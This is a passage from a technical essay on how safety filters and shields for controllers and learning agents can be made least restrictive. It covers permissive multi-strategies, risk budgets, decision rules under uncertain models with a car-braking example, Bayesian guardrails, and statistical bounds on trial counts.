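*Permissive strategy synthesis* keeps the limit on the total and ranks the filters that satisfy it. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) models the system as a game in which the controller and its environment choose actions and chance determines what follows. An ordinary strategy specifies which action the controller takes in each state. A *multi-strategy* θ specifies a non-empty set θ(s) of actions for each state s, and the controller may take any of them.

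A multi-strategy is *sound* if every strategy that uses only the allowed actions meets the specification, whatever the environment does. For the delivery robot, allowing one short cut is sound, but allowing both is not. The guarantee covers the worst choice among the allowed actions, so it doesn't depend on the robot choosing sensibly.

To compare sound multi-strategies, the designer gives each action in each state a *penalty* ψ(s, a), which the multi-strategy incurs if it disallows that action. In the simplest version, the total is

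$$\text{pen}(\theta)=\sum_{s}\ \sum_{a\notin\theta(s)}\psi(s,a).$$

A sound multi-strategy with the lowest possible total is *optimally permissive*. This *static* total counts every state equally, even one the system hardly ever reaches. A *dynamic* total is instead the expected sum of the penalties incurred during a run, in the worst case over everything the multi-strategy allows.

Dräger and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that moves between four locations. A second robot may get in its way when it moves east. The specification requires the robot to reach its goal in at most 5 moves on average. Going south and then east takes 3.5 moves on average, and going east and then south takes 5. Both routes meet the limit, so a multi-strategy can allow either first move. It then allows only south if the robot went east first, and only east if it went south first.

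The multi-strategy disallows only one move, which is going back north from the location south of the start. If each disallowed move carries a penalty of 1, the total penalty is 1, and no deterministic multi-strategy that meets the limit has a lower one. If the limit rises to 16 moves, going back north becomes acceptable too and the penalty falls to 0. The specification therefore determines how much the filter has to block, and the penalties determine which actions it blocks.

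### Blocking by lottery

A multi-strategy can also be *randomised*, meaning it picks the set of allowed actions at random each time the system reaches a state. Dräger and colleagues prove that this can achieve a lower penalty than any fixed choice of sets.

The delivery robot shows why. Suppose blocking either short cut costs 1. Any deterministic filter that keeps the risk within 5% has to block at least one of them, so its penalty is at least 1. Now let the filter always allow the first short cut and allow the second with probability q. If the robot takes every short cut it can, its risk is

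$$0.03+0.97\cdot 0.03\cdot q.$$

This stays within 5% as long as q is at most about 0.687. At that limit, the filter blocks the second short cut on only about 31% of trips, and its penalty is 0.31. The lottery uses the 2 percentage points of acceptable risk that the deterministic filter left unused.

By this measure, the lottery is less restrictive. But the penalty does not count unpredictability as a restriction, and an operator may dislike a filter that forbids on Tuesday what it allowed on Monday in the same situation.

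### Finding the best multi-strategy

Dräger and colleagues show that finding an optimally permissive multi-strategy is NP-hard, with static or dynamic penalties and with or without randomisation, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. They prove this by translating the knapsack problem, which involves packing the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit, into a question about multi-strategies. The delivery robot would face a similar problem on a longer trip. With 20 short cuts of different risk and usefulness, there are 2²⁰ combinations to consider, more than a million.

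For deterministic multi-strategies, they hand the problem to a solver for *mixed integer linear programming*, a standard method for optimising a linear quantity when some variables must be whole numbers. A variable y(s, a) is 1 if the multi-strategy allows action a in state s and 0 if it doesn't. The solver minimises the penalties of the actions with y = 0. Another variable, x(s), represents the lowest expected reward from state s under any allowed choice, and for each of the controller's actions it must satisfy

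$$x(s)\le r(s,a)+\sum_{t}P(t\mid s,a)\,x(t)+\big(1-y(s,a)\big),$$

where r is the immediate reward and P the probability of each next state t. The rewards are on a scale on which x never reaches 1. If y(s, a) = 0, the last term is 1 and the condition always holds, so a disallowed action no longer matters. If y(s, a) = 1, the action counts in full. The specification becomes a minimum value for x in the starting state.

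Solvers of this kind produce a series of improving solutions, each of which is a sound multi-strategy. An engineer who runs out of time can therefore stop early and use a filter that is safe but blocks more than necessary. For randomised multi-strategies, Dräger and colleagues approximate the best answer by allowing only probabilities that are multiples of 1/M. A larger M gives a closer approximation.

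They tried the deterministic method on six case studies that had from about 1,200 to 97,000 states. In the largest, where agents form teams to complete tasks, finding a single good strategy took 0.83 seconds. Finding the best multi-strategy took between 3.84 and about 249 seconds, depending on the solver and its settings. For a model of an investor with about 21,600 states, one solver needed 209 seconds and the other found no optimal solution within the five-minute limit.

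In the case study on household electricity, a stricter limit on cheating required heavier restrictions. The protocol asks users to wait for a random time before they start an appliance at a busy hour, and a selfish user can gain by ignoring this. Dräger and colleagues looked for the fewest restrictions on such a user that would keep the probability of cheating below a limit. The total penalty for these restrictions rose from 52 with a limit of 10% to 186 with a limit of 1%.

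### Who sets the penalties?

The penalties determine which of several safe filters is best, and nothing in the model of the system fixes their values. Dräger and colleagues say the penalties should reflect how important the actions are relative to each other, and that the totals need not mean anything by themselves. If blocking either short cut carries a penalty of 1 for the delivery robot, the two deterministic filters tie. If blocking the second carries a penalty of 2, the filter that allows the second short cut is better, although the risk of a fall is the same in both cases.

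In the case studies, the researchers set the penalties themselves. They penalised restricting the household user at certain times of day, so that restrictions would tend to fall at other times. For a phone app that monitors share prices, they set higher penalties for blocking the two most efficient data sources. These choices are reasonable, but a household that works night shifts might have chosen different times. The result is partly a judgement about whose actions matter, though calling it "optimally permissive" can make it look like a technical finding.

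The designer can postpone this judgement by not adding the penalties up. *Multi-weighted Reachability Games and Their Application to Permissiveness* (Brihaye and Goeminne, 2023) studies games in which the controller must reach a target while keeping several costs low, and applies the results to multi-strategies. If the designer ranks the costs in advance and uses lower-ranked ones only to break ties, there is a single best list of costs, and an algorithm can find it in polynomial time. If no cost takes priority, the result is a *Pareto frontier*, the set of outcomes in which no cost can be reduced without raising another. Computing it can take exponential time. For the delivery robot, the frontier of deterministic filters contains both ways of allowing one short cut, and the operator has to choose between them after seeing the options.

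### When something has to happen eventually

Sometimes no filter attains the lowest penalty, because every sound filter can be replaced by another with a lower one. Dräger and colleagues give an example with a single decision that can repeat for ever. The controller can stay where it is or move on, and the specification requires it to move on eventually. A filter that always allows both actions is unsound, because the controller can stay for ever. If the filter forbids staying with probability ε each time, the controller will have to move on sooner or later, and the static penalty is only ε. Any ε above zero works, so the designer can bring the penalty as close to zero as they like without reaching it.

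Requirements of this kind, called *liveness* requirements, are common in robotics. A robot may put off recharging for a while, but not for ever. A set of allowed actions for each state can't express this. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, therefore use *strategy templates*, which contain three kinds of rule:

- The controller must never take an *unsafe* action.
- It may take a *co-live* action only finitely many times.
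- If it keeps returning to the states where a *live group* of actions is available, it must keep taking actions from that group.

A single template covers infinitely many strategies, because it doesn't specify when the controller has to recharge. The shield enforces the template by adjusting a learned policy's action probabilities. It sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero and lowers that of a co-live action each time the robot takes it. For a live group, it adds γ times the number of chances the robot has passed up since it last took an action from the group to the probability of those actions. It then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

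Suppose a robot heads for its charger with probability 0.1 whenever it passes a certain junction. With γ = 0.05, after ten passes without recharging, the charger's weight is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 against 0.9 for everything else, so its probability is 40%. With γ = 0.01, it is about 18%. The shield also removes actions whose probability falls below a threshold, so the robot eventually has to go to the charger.

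Operators can change γ while the robot is running and raise it when the battery is low. Anand and colleagues prove that, for any chosen amount, small enough settings ensure that the shield lowers the probability of any acceptable history of a given length by less than that amount. As in the example with ε, there is always a gentler setting that still works, so someone has to decide how much delay is acceptable.

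### Shields that keep track of the remaining risk

A multi-strategy fixes in advance which of the delivery robot's short cuts are blocked. A shield with a memory can leave that choice to the robot. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) constructs such a shield for systems whose safety-relevant probabilities are known, by adding risk information to the state. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general version. Its main component is a *violation budget*, the probability of failure that the agent is still allowed over the rest of the run. The account here assumes exact probabilities.

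For each state s, the designer first computes β(s), the lowest probability of failure that any policy can achieve from there. The budget y starts at the overall limit, which must be at least β in the starting state. At each step, the agent proposes an action a together with a budget v(s′) for each possible next state s′. Every v(s′) must be at least β(s′), since the agent cannot promise less risk than the minimum. The agent may also choose at random between several such pairs. The shield accepts the proposal if the average of the new budgets is no more than the current one:

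$$\mathbb{E}_{(a,v)}\ \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[v(s')\big]\le y.$$

When the next state occurs, the budget that the agent assigned to it becomes the current budget.

The delivery robot starts with y = 0.05. A fall has a budget of 1, because failure is then certain. If the robot takes the first short cut, the condition is

$$0.03\cdot 1+0.97\cdot v\le 0.05,$$

so it can carry a budget of at most about 0.0206 to the second place. The second short cut requires 0.03, so the robot can't simply take it. It may take it with a probability of 0.0206/0.03, or about 69%, and otherwise use the detour. If the robot takes the first detour instead, it arrives with the full 0.05 and can take the second short cut freely.

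One shield therefore allows both plans, where a multi-strategy could allow only one, and it also allows the lottery. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that their shield allows every safe policy and no unsafe ones, so in this sense there is again a unique least restrictive answer. Merging two filters failed because the robot could start with one plan and finish with the other, which the budget prevents. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows that an agent can therefore find the best safe policy by looking for the best policy the shield allows.

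For systems with hidden events, Yin and Lafortune build something similar, an *all inclusive controller*, which lists every decision a filter can safely make given the states the system might be in. A filter is safe if and only if it always picks from this list. For the office, the list would initially offer a choice between opening the folder and allowing the email. The controller contains both maximal filters without merging them, but someone still has to pick one.

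The budget can be an expected cost instead of a probability. In *ProSh* (2025), it is how much cost the agent may still incur on average, with later costs counting for less.

### What the budget costs

The shield has to track the budget as well as the current state. The filters that guaranteed safety with certainty needed only the current state, so a designer could store them as a table of states and allowed actions. A budget can be any number between 0 and 1, so the same state can come with infinitely many budgets. The learning agent also has to take the budget into account and learn how to divide it among the possible next states, which makes its task larger.

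A budget also makes the rules harder to read. An operator can print a multi-strategy and see that it forbids the second short cut. With a budget, whether the robot may take that short cut depends on what it did at the first place and how it divided the risk. Two identical robots can propose the same action in the same place and get different answers, and explaining the difference requires looking at their histories.

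A shield that admits every safe policy also admits some strange ones. For example, a robot might choose at random, before each trip, between driving perfectly, with 95% probability, and driving off a ledge, with 5% probability. Its total risk is 5%, so the policy is safe by the operator's definition and the shield has to admit it. On the bad trips, the robot assigns itself a risk budget of 1, and the shield then blocks nothing. To prevent this, the operator needs a stricter specification, such as one that also limits the risk of each action, which would make the shield less permissive.

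## What could "least restrictive" mean when nobody is sure which actions are safe?

The car is again 10 m from the obstacle, but now the road condition is unknown. Suppose that, given the weather, there is a 2% chance of ice, a 28% chance of a wet road and a 70% chance of a dry one. The highest speed from which the car can stop within that distance is √(2 · b · 10), which is √20 ≈ 4.47 m/s on ice, √80 ≈ 8.94 m/s on a wet road and √160 ≈ 12.65 m/s on a dry one. The filter has to set a single speed limit while the road condition is unknown.

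The exact criterion is to block an action only if nothing done afterwards could keep the system safe. When nobody is sure which actions are safe, this criterion no longer determines which actions to block. At least five others could replace it, and each could arguably be called "least restrictive".

### Five rules, three speed limits

A *model* m is one complete description of how the system might behave, such as "the road is wet". The true model is m\*, and 𝓜 is the set of models that the designer considers plausible. The probability that action a is safe, p(a), is the total probability of the models under which it is safe. The designer picks the small numbers δ and ε. C_miss and C_block measure how bad a miss and a false block are.

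| | Rule | The filter allows action a exactly when |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | True-model rule | a is safe under m\* |
| 2 | Worst-case rule | a is safe under every m in 𝓜 |
| 3 | High-probability rule | p(a) ≥ 1 − δ |
| 4 | Proof-of-danger rule | p(a) > ε |
| 5 | Expected-cost rule | (1 − p(a)) · C_miss < p(a) · C_block |

For the car, an action is a speed v, and its probability of being safe falls in steps:

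$$p(v)=\begin{cases}1 & v\le 4.47\\ 0.98 & 4.47<v\le 8.94\\ 0.70 & 8.94<v\le 12.65\\ 0 & v>12.65\end{cases}$$

**The true-model rule** gives whichever of the three limits fits the road today. It is the perfect filter that Hsu and colleagues and Oh and colleagues define. Nobody can compute it without knowing the road, but it is still useful as a standard because false blocks and misses are errors relative to it.

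**The worst-case rule** gives 4.47 m/s, the only limit that is safe on ice. Robust shields apply the same rule to Markov decision processes. For example, *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (2025) looks for the multi-strategy that allows the most actions while meeting a specification for every transition probability within given intervals.

The wording of this rule could be read to allow a different safe policy for each model. Suppose a robot can enter a corridor with two exits, one of which leads to a drop, and nobody knows which. There is a safe exit under either model, but the robot can't tell which exit it is without knowing which model is true, so entering is not safe in any useful sense. The robust condition in the review by Hsu and colleagues avoids this problem by requiring a single policy that works against every disturbance the designer allows for.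 The car has such a policy, since full braking is the best response on all three roads.

The speed limit under **the high-probability rule** depends on δ. At δ = 5%, a speed must have p(v) ≥ 0.95, so the limit is 8.94 m/s. At δ = 1%, it must have p(v) ≥ 0.99, so the limit is 4.47 m/s. The limit jumps at δ = 2%, the probability of ice. At δ = 0, this rule is the same as the worst-case rule, provided every plausible model has positive probability.

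Hsu and colleagues recommend probabilistic guarantees where uncertainty is high and the stakes are limited, as with a robot vacuum cleaner. They are wary of using such guarantees for cars, because many dangerous events are so rare that a statistical assessment can miss them.

The choice between these two rules also arises when the robot is unsure of its own position. Van Dolderen's master's thesis, *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control* (2025), explains that a margin wide enough for the largest possible position error can close a gap the robot could have driven through. A margin of two standard deviations may leave the gap open, but the protection then depends on how accurate the model of the errors is.

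**The proof-of-danger rule** gives a limit of 12.65 m/s at ε = 5%. Speeds up to that limit are safe with probability 70%, and higher speeds are never safe, so any cut-off ε below 70% gives the same limit.

**The expected-cost rule** compares two losses. Allowing an action costs C_miss if it turns out to be unsafe, and blocking it costs C_block if it was safe. Rearranging the condition in the table gives

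$$\frac{C_{\text{miss}}}{C_{\text{block}}}<\frac{p(a)}{1-p(a)}.$$

For speeds between 4.47 and 8.94 m/s, the right-hand side is 0.98/0.02 = 49, and for speeds between 8.94 and 12.65 m/s it is 0.70/0.30 ≈ 2.33. If a miss costs less than 2.33 times as much as a false block, the limit is therefore 12.65 m/s. Between 2.33 and 49 times it is 8.94 m/s, and above 49 times it is 4.47 m/s. (At exactly 2.33 or 49, the two losses are equal, and the rule as written blocks.)

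| Speed limit | Roads on which it permits a crash | Roads on which it is needlessly low | Rules that lead to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.47 m/s | none | wet and dry (98%) | worst-case; high-probability with δ = 1%; expected-cost if a miss costs over 49 times as much |
| 8.94 m/s | ice (2%) | dry (70%) | high-probability with δ = 5%; expected-cost if a miss costs 2.33 to 49 times as much |
| 12.65 m/s | ice and wet (30%) | none | proof-of-danger with ε = 5%; expected-cost if a miss costs less than 2.33 times as much |

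The last three rules compare p(a) with a cut-off, and each cut-off implies how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Requiring a 95% probability of safety makes sense if a miss is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as bad as a false block, and requiring 99% makes sense if it is 99 times as bad. The proof-of-danger rule with a 5% cut-off implies the reverse, that a false block is 19 times as bad as a miss. Few people would accept that for a car, though it may be reasonable for a spelling checker. Content moderators face the same trade-off when they set a classifier's threshold.

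The expected-cost rule makes the ratio explicit, but a single ratio is a simplification. On ice, a car that enters the last 10 m at 8.94 m/s hits the obstacle at √(80 − 20) ≈ 7.7 m/s, while one that enters at 12.65 m/s hits it at √(160 − 20) ≈ 11.8 m/s, which is much worse. A careful designer would make the cost of a miss rise with speed and the cost of a false block rise with how much the driver has to slow down.

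### Which models count as plausible?

The worst-case rule doesn't use probabilities itself, but the designer may need them to decide which models belong to 𝓜. Leaving out ice because a 2% chance seems negligible raises the limit to 8.94 m/s, while adding a surface on which the car brakes at only 0.5 m/s² lowers it to √10 ≈ 3.16 m/s.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a precise test for plausibility. Its guardrail ranks theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The guardrail blocks an action if any theory it keeps predicts a risk of harm above a threshold C.

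The most probable theory, the dry road, always stays on the list. The wet road stays if α is at most 0.28/0.98 ≈ 0.29, and ice stays if α is at most 0.02. Setting the speed limit for the worst plausible case can therefore produce all three answers: 12.65 m/s at α = 0.5, 8.94 m/s at α = 0.1 and 4.47 m/s at α = 0.01.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory stays on the list throughout with probability at least 1 − δ if α is less than δ times that theory's starting probability. If the true theory is that the road is icy, with a starting probability of 2%, and δ is 5%, then α has to be below 0.05 · 0.02 = 0.001. A designer who wants this guarantee even when the true theory starts out improbable must therefore choose a very small α, which also keeps other improbable theories on the list.

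They compared this guardrail with three others in a simulated game. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps, without knowing how its rewards depended on each action's features. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game, so the agent's goal of earning rewards conflicted with safety. One of the three other guardrails averaged the predictions of all theories, weighting each theory by its probability. Another used only the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted risk. The third used the true theory, which a guardrail would not normally have.

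The cautious guardrail's behaviour depended strongly on α, which was tested over 10,000 games per setting. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it seldom intervened and the agent died often. At values in between, it performed much like the guardrail that averaged the theories. The guardrail that multiplied probability by risk was about as cautious as the cautious guardrail with α close to 0. Bengio and colleagues list over-caution as an open problem because simple theories that fit all the data may still predict harm from harmless actions.

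### Who has to prove what?

A driver wants to approach the obstacle at 10 m/s. The road is probably dry but may be wet or icy, so nobody has shown that this speed is either safe or dangerous. The worst-case rule and the high-probability rule block it, but the proof-of-danger rule allows it. With both cut-offs at 5%, the high-probability and proof-of-danger rules differ on every action whose probability of being safe is above 5% and below 95%.

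The choice of rule therefore determines who bears the burden of proof. The worst-case and high-probability rules block an action until there is enough evidence that it is safe, so doubt counts against the person proposing it. The proof-of-danger rule allows an action until there is enough evidence that it is unsafe, so doubt counts against the people it might hurt. The expected-cost rule favors neither side by default. If allowing an unsafe action is as bad as blocking a safe one, it allows any action that is more likely than not to be safe. It requires a higher probability of safety when allowing an unsafe action is the worse mistake, and a lower one when blocking a safe action is worse.

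Researchers who study learning under safety constraints often compute both a pessimistic and an optimistic estimate of what is safe. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026), the pessimistic safe set contains states that meet the safety constraint with high probability, and the optimistic set contains every state that could be safe. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) makes the same distinction for policies. A pessimistic policy is safe under every plausible model, and an optimistic policy is safe under at least one of them.

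The true set lies between the two, apart from a small tolerance. For the car, the pessimistic set ends at 4.47 m/s and the optimistic set at 12.65 m/s. Evidence can narrow the gap, but some safe policies may never be shown to be safe, because the only way to reach them is to try something that might be unsafe.

A long-standing principle in computer security is that a system should refuse access unless there is a reason to grant it, because the designers of a large system will fail to think some objects through. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls this "fail-safe defaults" and credits the idea to E. Glaser. The lecture slides *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017) reproduce part of the paper.

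Their other argument is that people are more likely to notice when a system wrongly blocks someone than when it wrongly lets someone in. If a system grants access only by explicit permission, a mistake tends to lock out someone who should have got in, and that person soon reports it. If the system instead lists what to refuse, a mistake tends to let in someone who should have stayed out, and nobody may notice during normal use. This is a good reason to demand proof of safety, but it depends on the blocked person knowing about the block and being able to complain.

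It also depends on refusal being safe. Massacci, in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, objects that Saltzer and Schroeder were thinking of systems that hold information, where a refused user is no worse off than before. When software controls physical things, a refusal can leave the user worse off. Massacci's starkest case is the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, in which faulty sensors gave the anti-stall software false readings. By his account, the pilots tried to override the software, and nine seconds later it denied the override and put the aircraft into a dive.

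A rule that looks only at the proposed action can go wrong in the same way. Suppose that holding the speed carries a 2% risk of a crash, but a lorry is following so closely that braking hard carries a 3% risk. The high-probability rule with δ = 1% blocks the driver's proposal to hold the speed and replaces it with hard braking, which is more dangerous.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, compare the action with its alternative instead. They propose a guardrail for an AI system that answers questions about the world. It withholds an answer if

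$$\operatorname{logit}P(H\mid\text{release})-\operatorname{logit}P(H\mid\text{withhold})\ge\alpha,$$

where H is a harm that the designers have specified and logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)). Here α is the acceptable increase in risk. For the car with the lorry behind it, the difference is negative, so a rule of this form would let the driver continue. Bengio and colleagues nonetheless assume that withholding is the cautious choice, and say that settings where silence carries a risk of its own need a separate analysis.

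### One action or a whole run?

All five rules, as written, judge one action at a time. Control engineers distinguish such *stagewise* limits on risk from *mission-wide* limits, which apply to a whole run (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026, *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*).

Suppose the car has to stop ten times in a day, and each time the driver approaches at 8.94 m/s, as the high-probability rule with δ = 5% permits. If each stop is on a different road whose condition is independent of the others, the probability of at least one crash is

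$$1-0.98^{10}\approx 0.183.$$

If all ten stops are on the same road and its surface doesn't change, the probability of a crash is only 2%, because either the road is icy and the car crashes at the first stop, or it isn't and all ten stops succeed. At the start of both days, each stop has the same risk, so the total risk depends on whether the uncertainty is about one lasting fact or about something that chance decides again each time.

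*Boole's inequality* gives an upper bound that holds in both cases, because the probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Here the sum is 20%. To keep the whole day's risk below 5%, the designer can allow each stop a tenth of that, or 0.5%. This limits the driver to 4.47 m/s at every stop, although on ten independent roads the driver could approach two of the obstacles at 8.94 m/s with a total risk of 3.96%. Engineers can reduce this unnecessary restriction by dividing the risk unequally, but then they face the delivery robot's problem of who gets the risky steps.

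A filter that can't coordinate its decisions has to assume the worst about the other steps. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) calls this a *pessimistic* shield. It would block both of the delivery robot's short cuts, although taking either one alone is acceptable.

Cordiano and colleagues avoid Boole's inequality by recording whether the system has already failed, then adding up the probabilities that the *first* failure happens at step 1, at step 2 and so on. No run can have two first failures, so the sum is exactly the probability of ever failing. Their calculation also shows that to limit the probability of failure over an endless run, the probability of a first failure must fall towards zero fast enough to keep the sum within the limit. A constant risk at every step, however small, eventually makes failure almost certain if the steps are independent.

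A per-step safety guarantee can weaken quickly over long runs. In *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems*, Lederer, Noorani and Krause (2025) call a policy K-step δ-safe if it avoids failure for K steps with probability at least 1 − δ, accounting for both random noise and the unknown dynamics. Their bound depends on the product of a safety margin and a measure of risk aversion. If the product is 5, the guaranteed probability of safety is multiplied by about 0.993 at each step, so it falls to about 51% after 100 steps. If the product is 10, it is still about 99.5% after 100 steps. These are lower bounds, so the true probability may be higher.

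*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds up the risks in simulated driving, so its limit on the total probability of a violation grows in proportion to time. Its guarantee for each block of steps relies partly on conformal calibration, which sets thresholds from held-out examples.

The exploding game in Bengio and colleagues (2024) shows this effect. With a threshold of C = 0.1, even the guardrail that knew the true theory let the agent die often. If every action carries a 10% risk, the probability of dying within 25 steps is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. Knowing the true theory doesn't prevent this, because the threshold limits the risk of each action, not the total. Bengio and colleagues (2026) therefore use one threshold for each answer and another for everything the system releases. They warn that many individually acceptable answers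 could add up to a larger effect, and leave open how best to divide the total limit among the answers.

Small losses can add up even when no single choice is dangerous. In *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, Song and Marrero (2026) construct menus of treatments for high blood pressure that let doctors and patients choose at each decision. They apply the worst-case rule to the whole course of treatment. The expected loss must stay within a limit whatever people choose and whichever plausible forecast of blood pressure and cholesterol is right. They measure this loss against the best treatment plan under the same forecast.

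With a limit of 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years, or about 11 days in full health, the method could offer a choice to 93.6% of the roughly 32 million US adults in the study who had more than one admissible treatment. When Song and Marrero built the menus without accounting for uncertainty in the forecasts, the menus met the limit for only 0.2%.

### When the filter knows the model but cannot search every plan

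The filter by Park and colleagues comes closest to the proof-of-danger rule, because there is a limit on how often it may block when safe plans are common. But it deals with a different kind of uncertainty, which arises because there are too many possible plans to check, even though the model is exact and has no randomness.

At each step, the filter does the following:

1. It calculates the state that the proposed action would lead to.
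2. It draws N plans at random, each a sequence of H future actions, and simulates them from that state.
3. If at least one plan avoids the failure set throughout, it passes the proposed action on and stores the safest plan as the new backup.
4. If every plan fails, it carries out the next action of the backup it stored earlier.

Every plan must end in a state where the system can remain safe, such as standing still. The stored backup never runs out because the filter can always add another step of standing still. Park and colleagues prove that if the filter finds a safe plan at the first step, the system stays safe forever. The plans must be long enough for the robot to brake to a halt.

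The second guarantee concerns false blocks. The filter is *ε-restrictive* if it overrides a proposal only when a randomly drawn plan would be safe with probability at most ε. No finite number of samples can make this certain, so Park and colleagues add a confidence parameter β and require

$$N\ge\frac{2}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta}+1\right).$$

With ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, the formula gives 20 · (36.84 + 1) ≈ 756.8, so the filter draws 757 plans. This is enough because, if more than 10% of plans were safe, the probability that N independent draws all miss them would be below 0.9^N, which is less than 10⁻¹⁶ at N = 350. The formula gives a larger number because it comes from a general theorem about optimising with random samples.

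The guarantee holds for any way of drawing plans, but how useful it is depends heavily on which one the designer chooses. Park and colleagues start with 12 trial plans and improve them in five rounds. Each round moves the plans away from danger and away from each other, so that some may pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right. The filter then samples around these plans. The older *cross-entropy method* (CEM) samples around a single average plan. In a simulation with several obstacles, the robot reached its goal with the new method but got stuck with CEM.

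The researchers then fixed the robot's speed and direction, placed it at every point of a fine grid, and counted the positions where each filter intervened. At each of those positions, they sampled another 100,000 plans to see how many were safe.

| ε | Plans drawn | Interventions, new method | Interventions, CEM | Highest share of safe plans, new method | Highest share of safe plans, CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
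| 0.2 | 379 | 4,717 | 5,794 | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 757 | 4,672 | 5,730 | 0.39% | 0.36% |
| 0.01 | 7,569 | 4,549 | 5,601 | 0.084% | 0.043% |

Both filters stayed well within the limit on safe plans, and CEM did slightly better by that measure, but at ε = 0.1 it intervened at 1,058 more positions than the new method. The new method lets a proposal through only after finding a safe plan, so the CEM filter intervened at 1,058 or more positions where a safe plan existed. Switching from CEM to the new method reduced interventions by over 18%, while drawing 20 times as many plans with the new method reduced them by less than 4%. Park and colleagues acknowledge that ε is not an absolute measure of how restrictive a filter is, because it depends on how the filter draws its plans.

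They also tested the filter at a simulated crossing without traffic lights, where a learned controller drove all the cars. In 100 test cases for each of three, four and five cars, the controller alone caused 4, 12 and 15 collisions. With the filter there were no collisions, but it intervened in 8, 21 and 38 cases. At least 4, 9 and 23 of those cases would have ended without a collision even without the filter.

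The proof-of-danger rule's 5% cut-off for an unknown road illustrates the idea but is not a result from Park and colleagues. In their setting, one safe plan among thousands is enough because the filter can select it, but nobody can select the road surface, so having one safe surface among several possibilities is not enough.

Their filter also has to keep the system safe while limiting false blocks. These aims are compatible with an exact model but conflict on the unknown road. Guaranteeing safety requires a speed limit of at most 4.47 m/s, while blocking only speeds that are at most 5% likely to be safe requires a limit of at least 12.65 m/s. Searching more plans cannot close that gap, because full braking is already the best plan on every road.

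## What does it cost to be safe under every plausible model, and can learning reduce it?

The operator of the delivery robot knew that each short cut carries a 3% risk of a fall. In practice, someone has to estimate that risk from test runs, and if the estimate happens to be too low, the filter will allow more risk than the operator accepted. A filter that follows the worst-case rule guards against this by allowing only actions that are safe under every plausible model. As a result, it also blocks some actions that are actually safe, and how many it blocks depends mainly on how much data the designers have.

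### An adversary that picks the probabilities

An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) gives one probability for each possible next state, while a *robust MDP* gives a set of possible probabilities, such as 2% to 4%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe a robust MDP as a game in which the agent picks an action and an imaginary adversary then picks probabilities from the sets. A policy is safe if its risk of failure stays within the operator's limit whichever probabilities the adversary picks.

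The adversary can do more harm than any single model because it may pick new probabilities at every step. Suppose a floor tilts either left or right, and nobody knows which. A robot has a 4% chance of falling at the first doorway if the floor tilts left, and a 4% chance of falling at the second if it tilts right. Either way, the total risk is 4%. The adversary can tilt the floor left at the first doorway and right at the second, which raises the risk to 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%. If the limit is 5%, the shield will block the route even though it is acceptable under either tilt.

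### How many trials does an action need?

The sets usually come from counting. Suppose an action is tried n times and leads to x falls. The *Clopper-Pearson interval* covers the failure probabilities that fit this count reasonably well. Its upper end is the probability at which x or fewer falls would occur τ/2 of the time, and its lower end is the probability at which x or more would. The interval contains the true probability with probability at least 1 − τ, whatever the true value is.

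If none of the trials fails, the lower end is 0 and the upper end is

$$p=1-\left(\frac{\tau}{2}\right)^{1/n}.$$

For 95% confidence, τ is 0.05. After 100 trials without a fall, the upper end is still 3.6%. To bring it below 1%, n has to satisfy 0.99ⁿ < 0.025, which means

$$n>\frac{\ln 0.025}{\ln 0.99}\approx 367.04.$$

Certifying that an action's risk is below 1% therefore takes 368 trials without a fall, or 555 trials if there is one fall. Certifying a risk below 0.1% takes 3,688 trials without a fall.

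A shield depends on many such intervals, all of which have to be right. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore divide the permitted error among all the transitions, which makes each interval wider. With 95% confidence in the whole model, the 368 trials become 1,055 for 1,000 transitions and 1,513 for 100,000. The number grows slowly, but that many trials are needed for every action in every state.

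The choice of statistical method matters too. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use Hoeffding's inequality, which puts a margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

around each estimate, where δ is the permitted error. This formula is simple, but the margin doesn't shrink when failures are rare. A margin of 1% at 95% confidence takes 18,445 trials, about fifty times as many as the Clopper-Pearson interval needs for an action that never fails. Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that other methods may give tighter intervals. Some false blocks thus come from the statistics and would disappear with a better formula and the same data.

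Counting can never prove that something is impossible. Even if the robot has never fallen, the upper end of the interval is above zero, so the adversary may always let it fall occasionally. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues deal with this by assuming either that the designer knows which transitions can happen or that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. If that minimum is 1%, then 368 trials that all end in the same state are enough to rule out any other outcome at 95% confidence.

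### The robust shield

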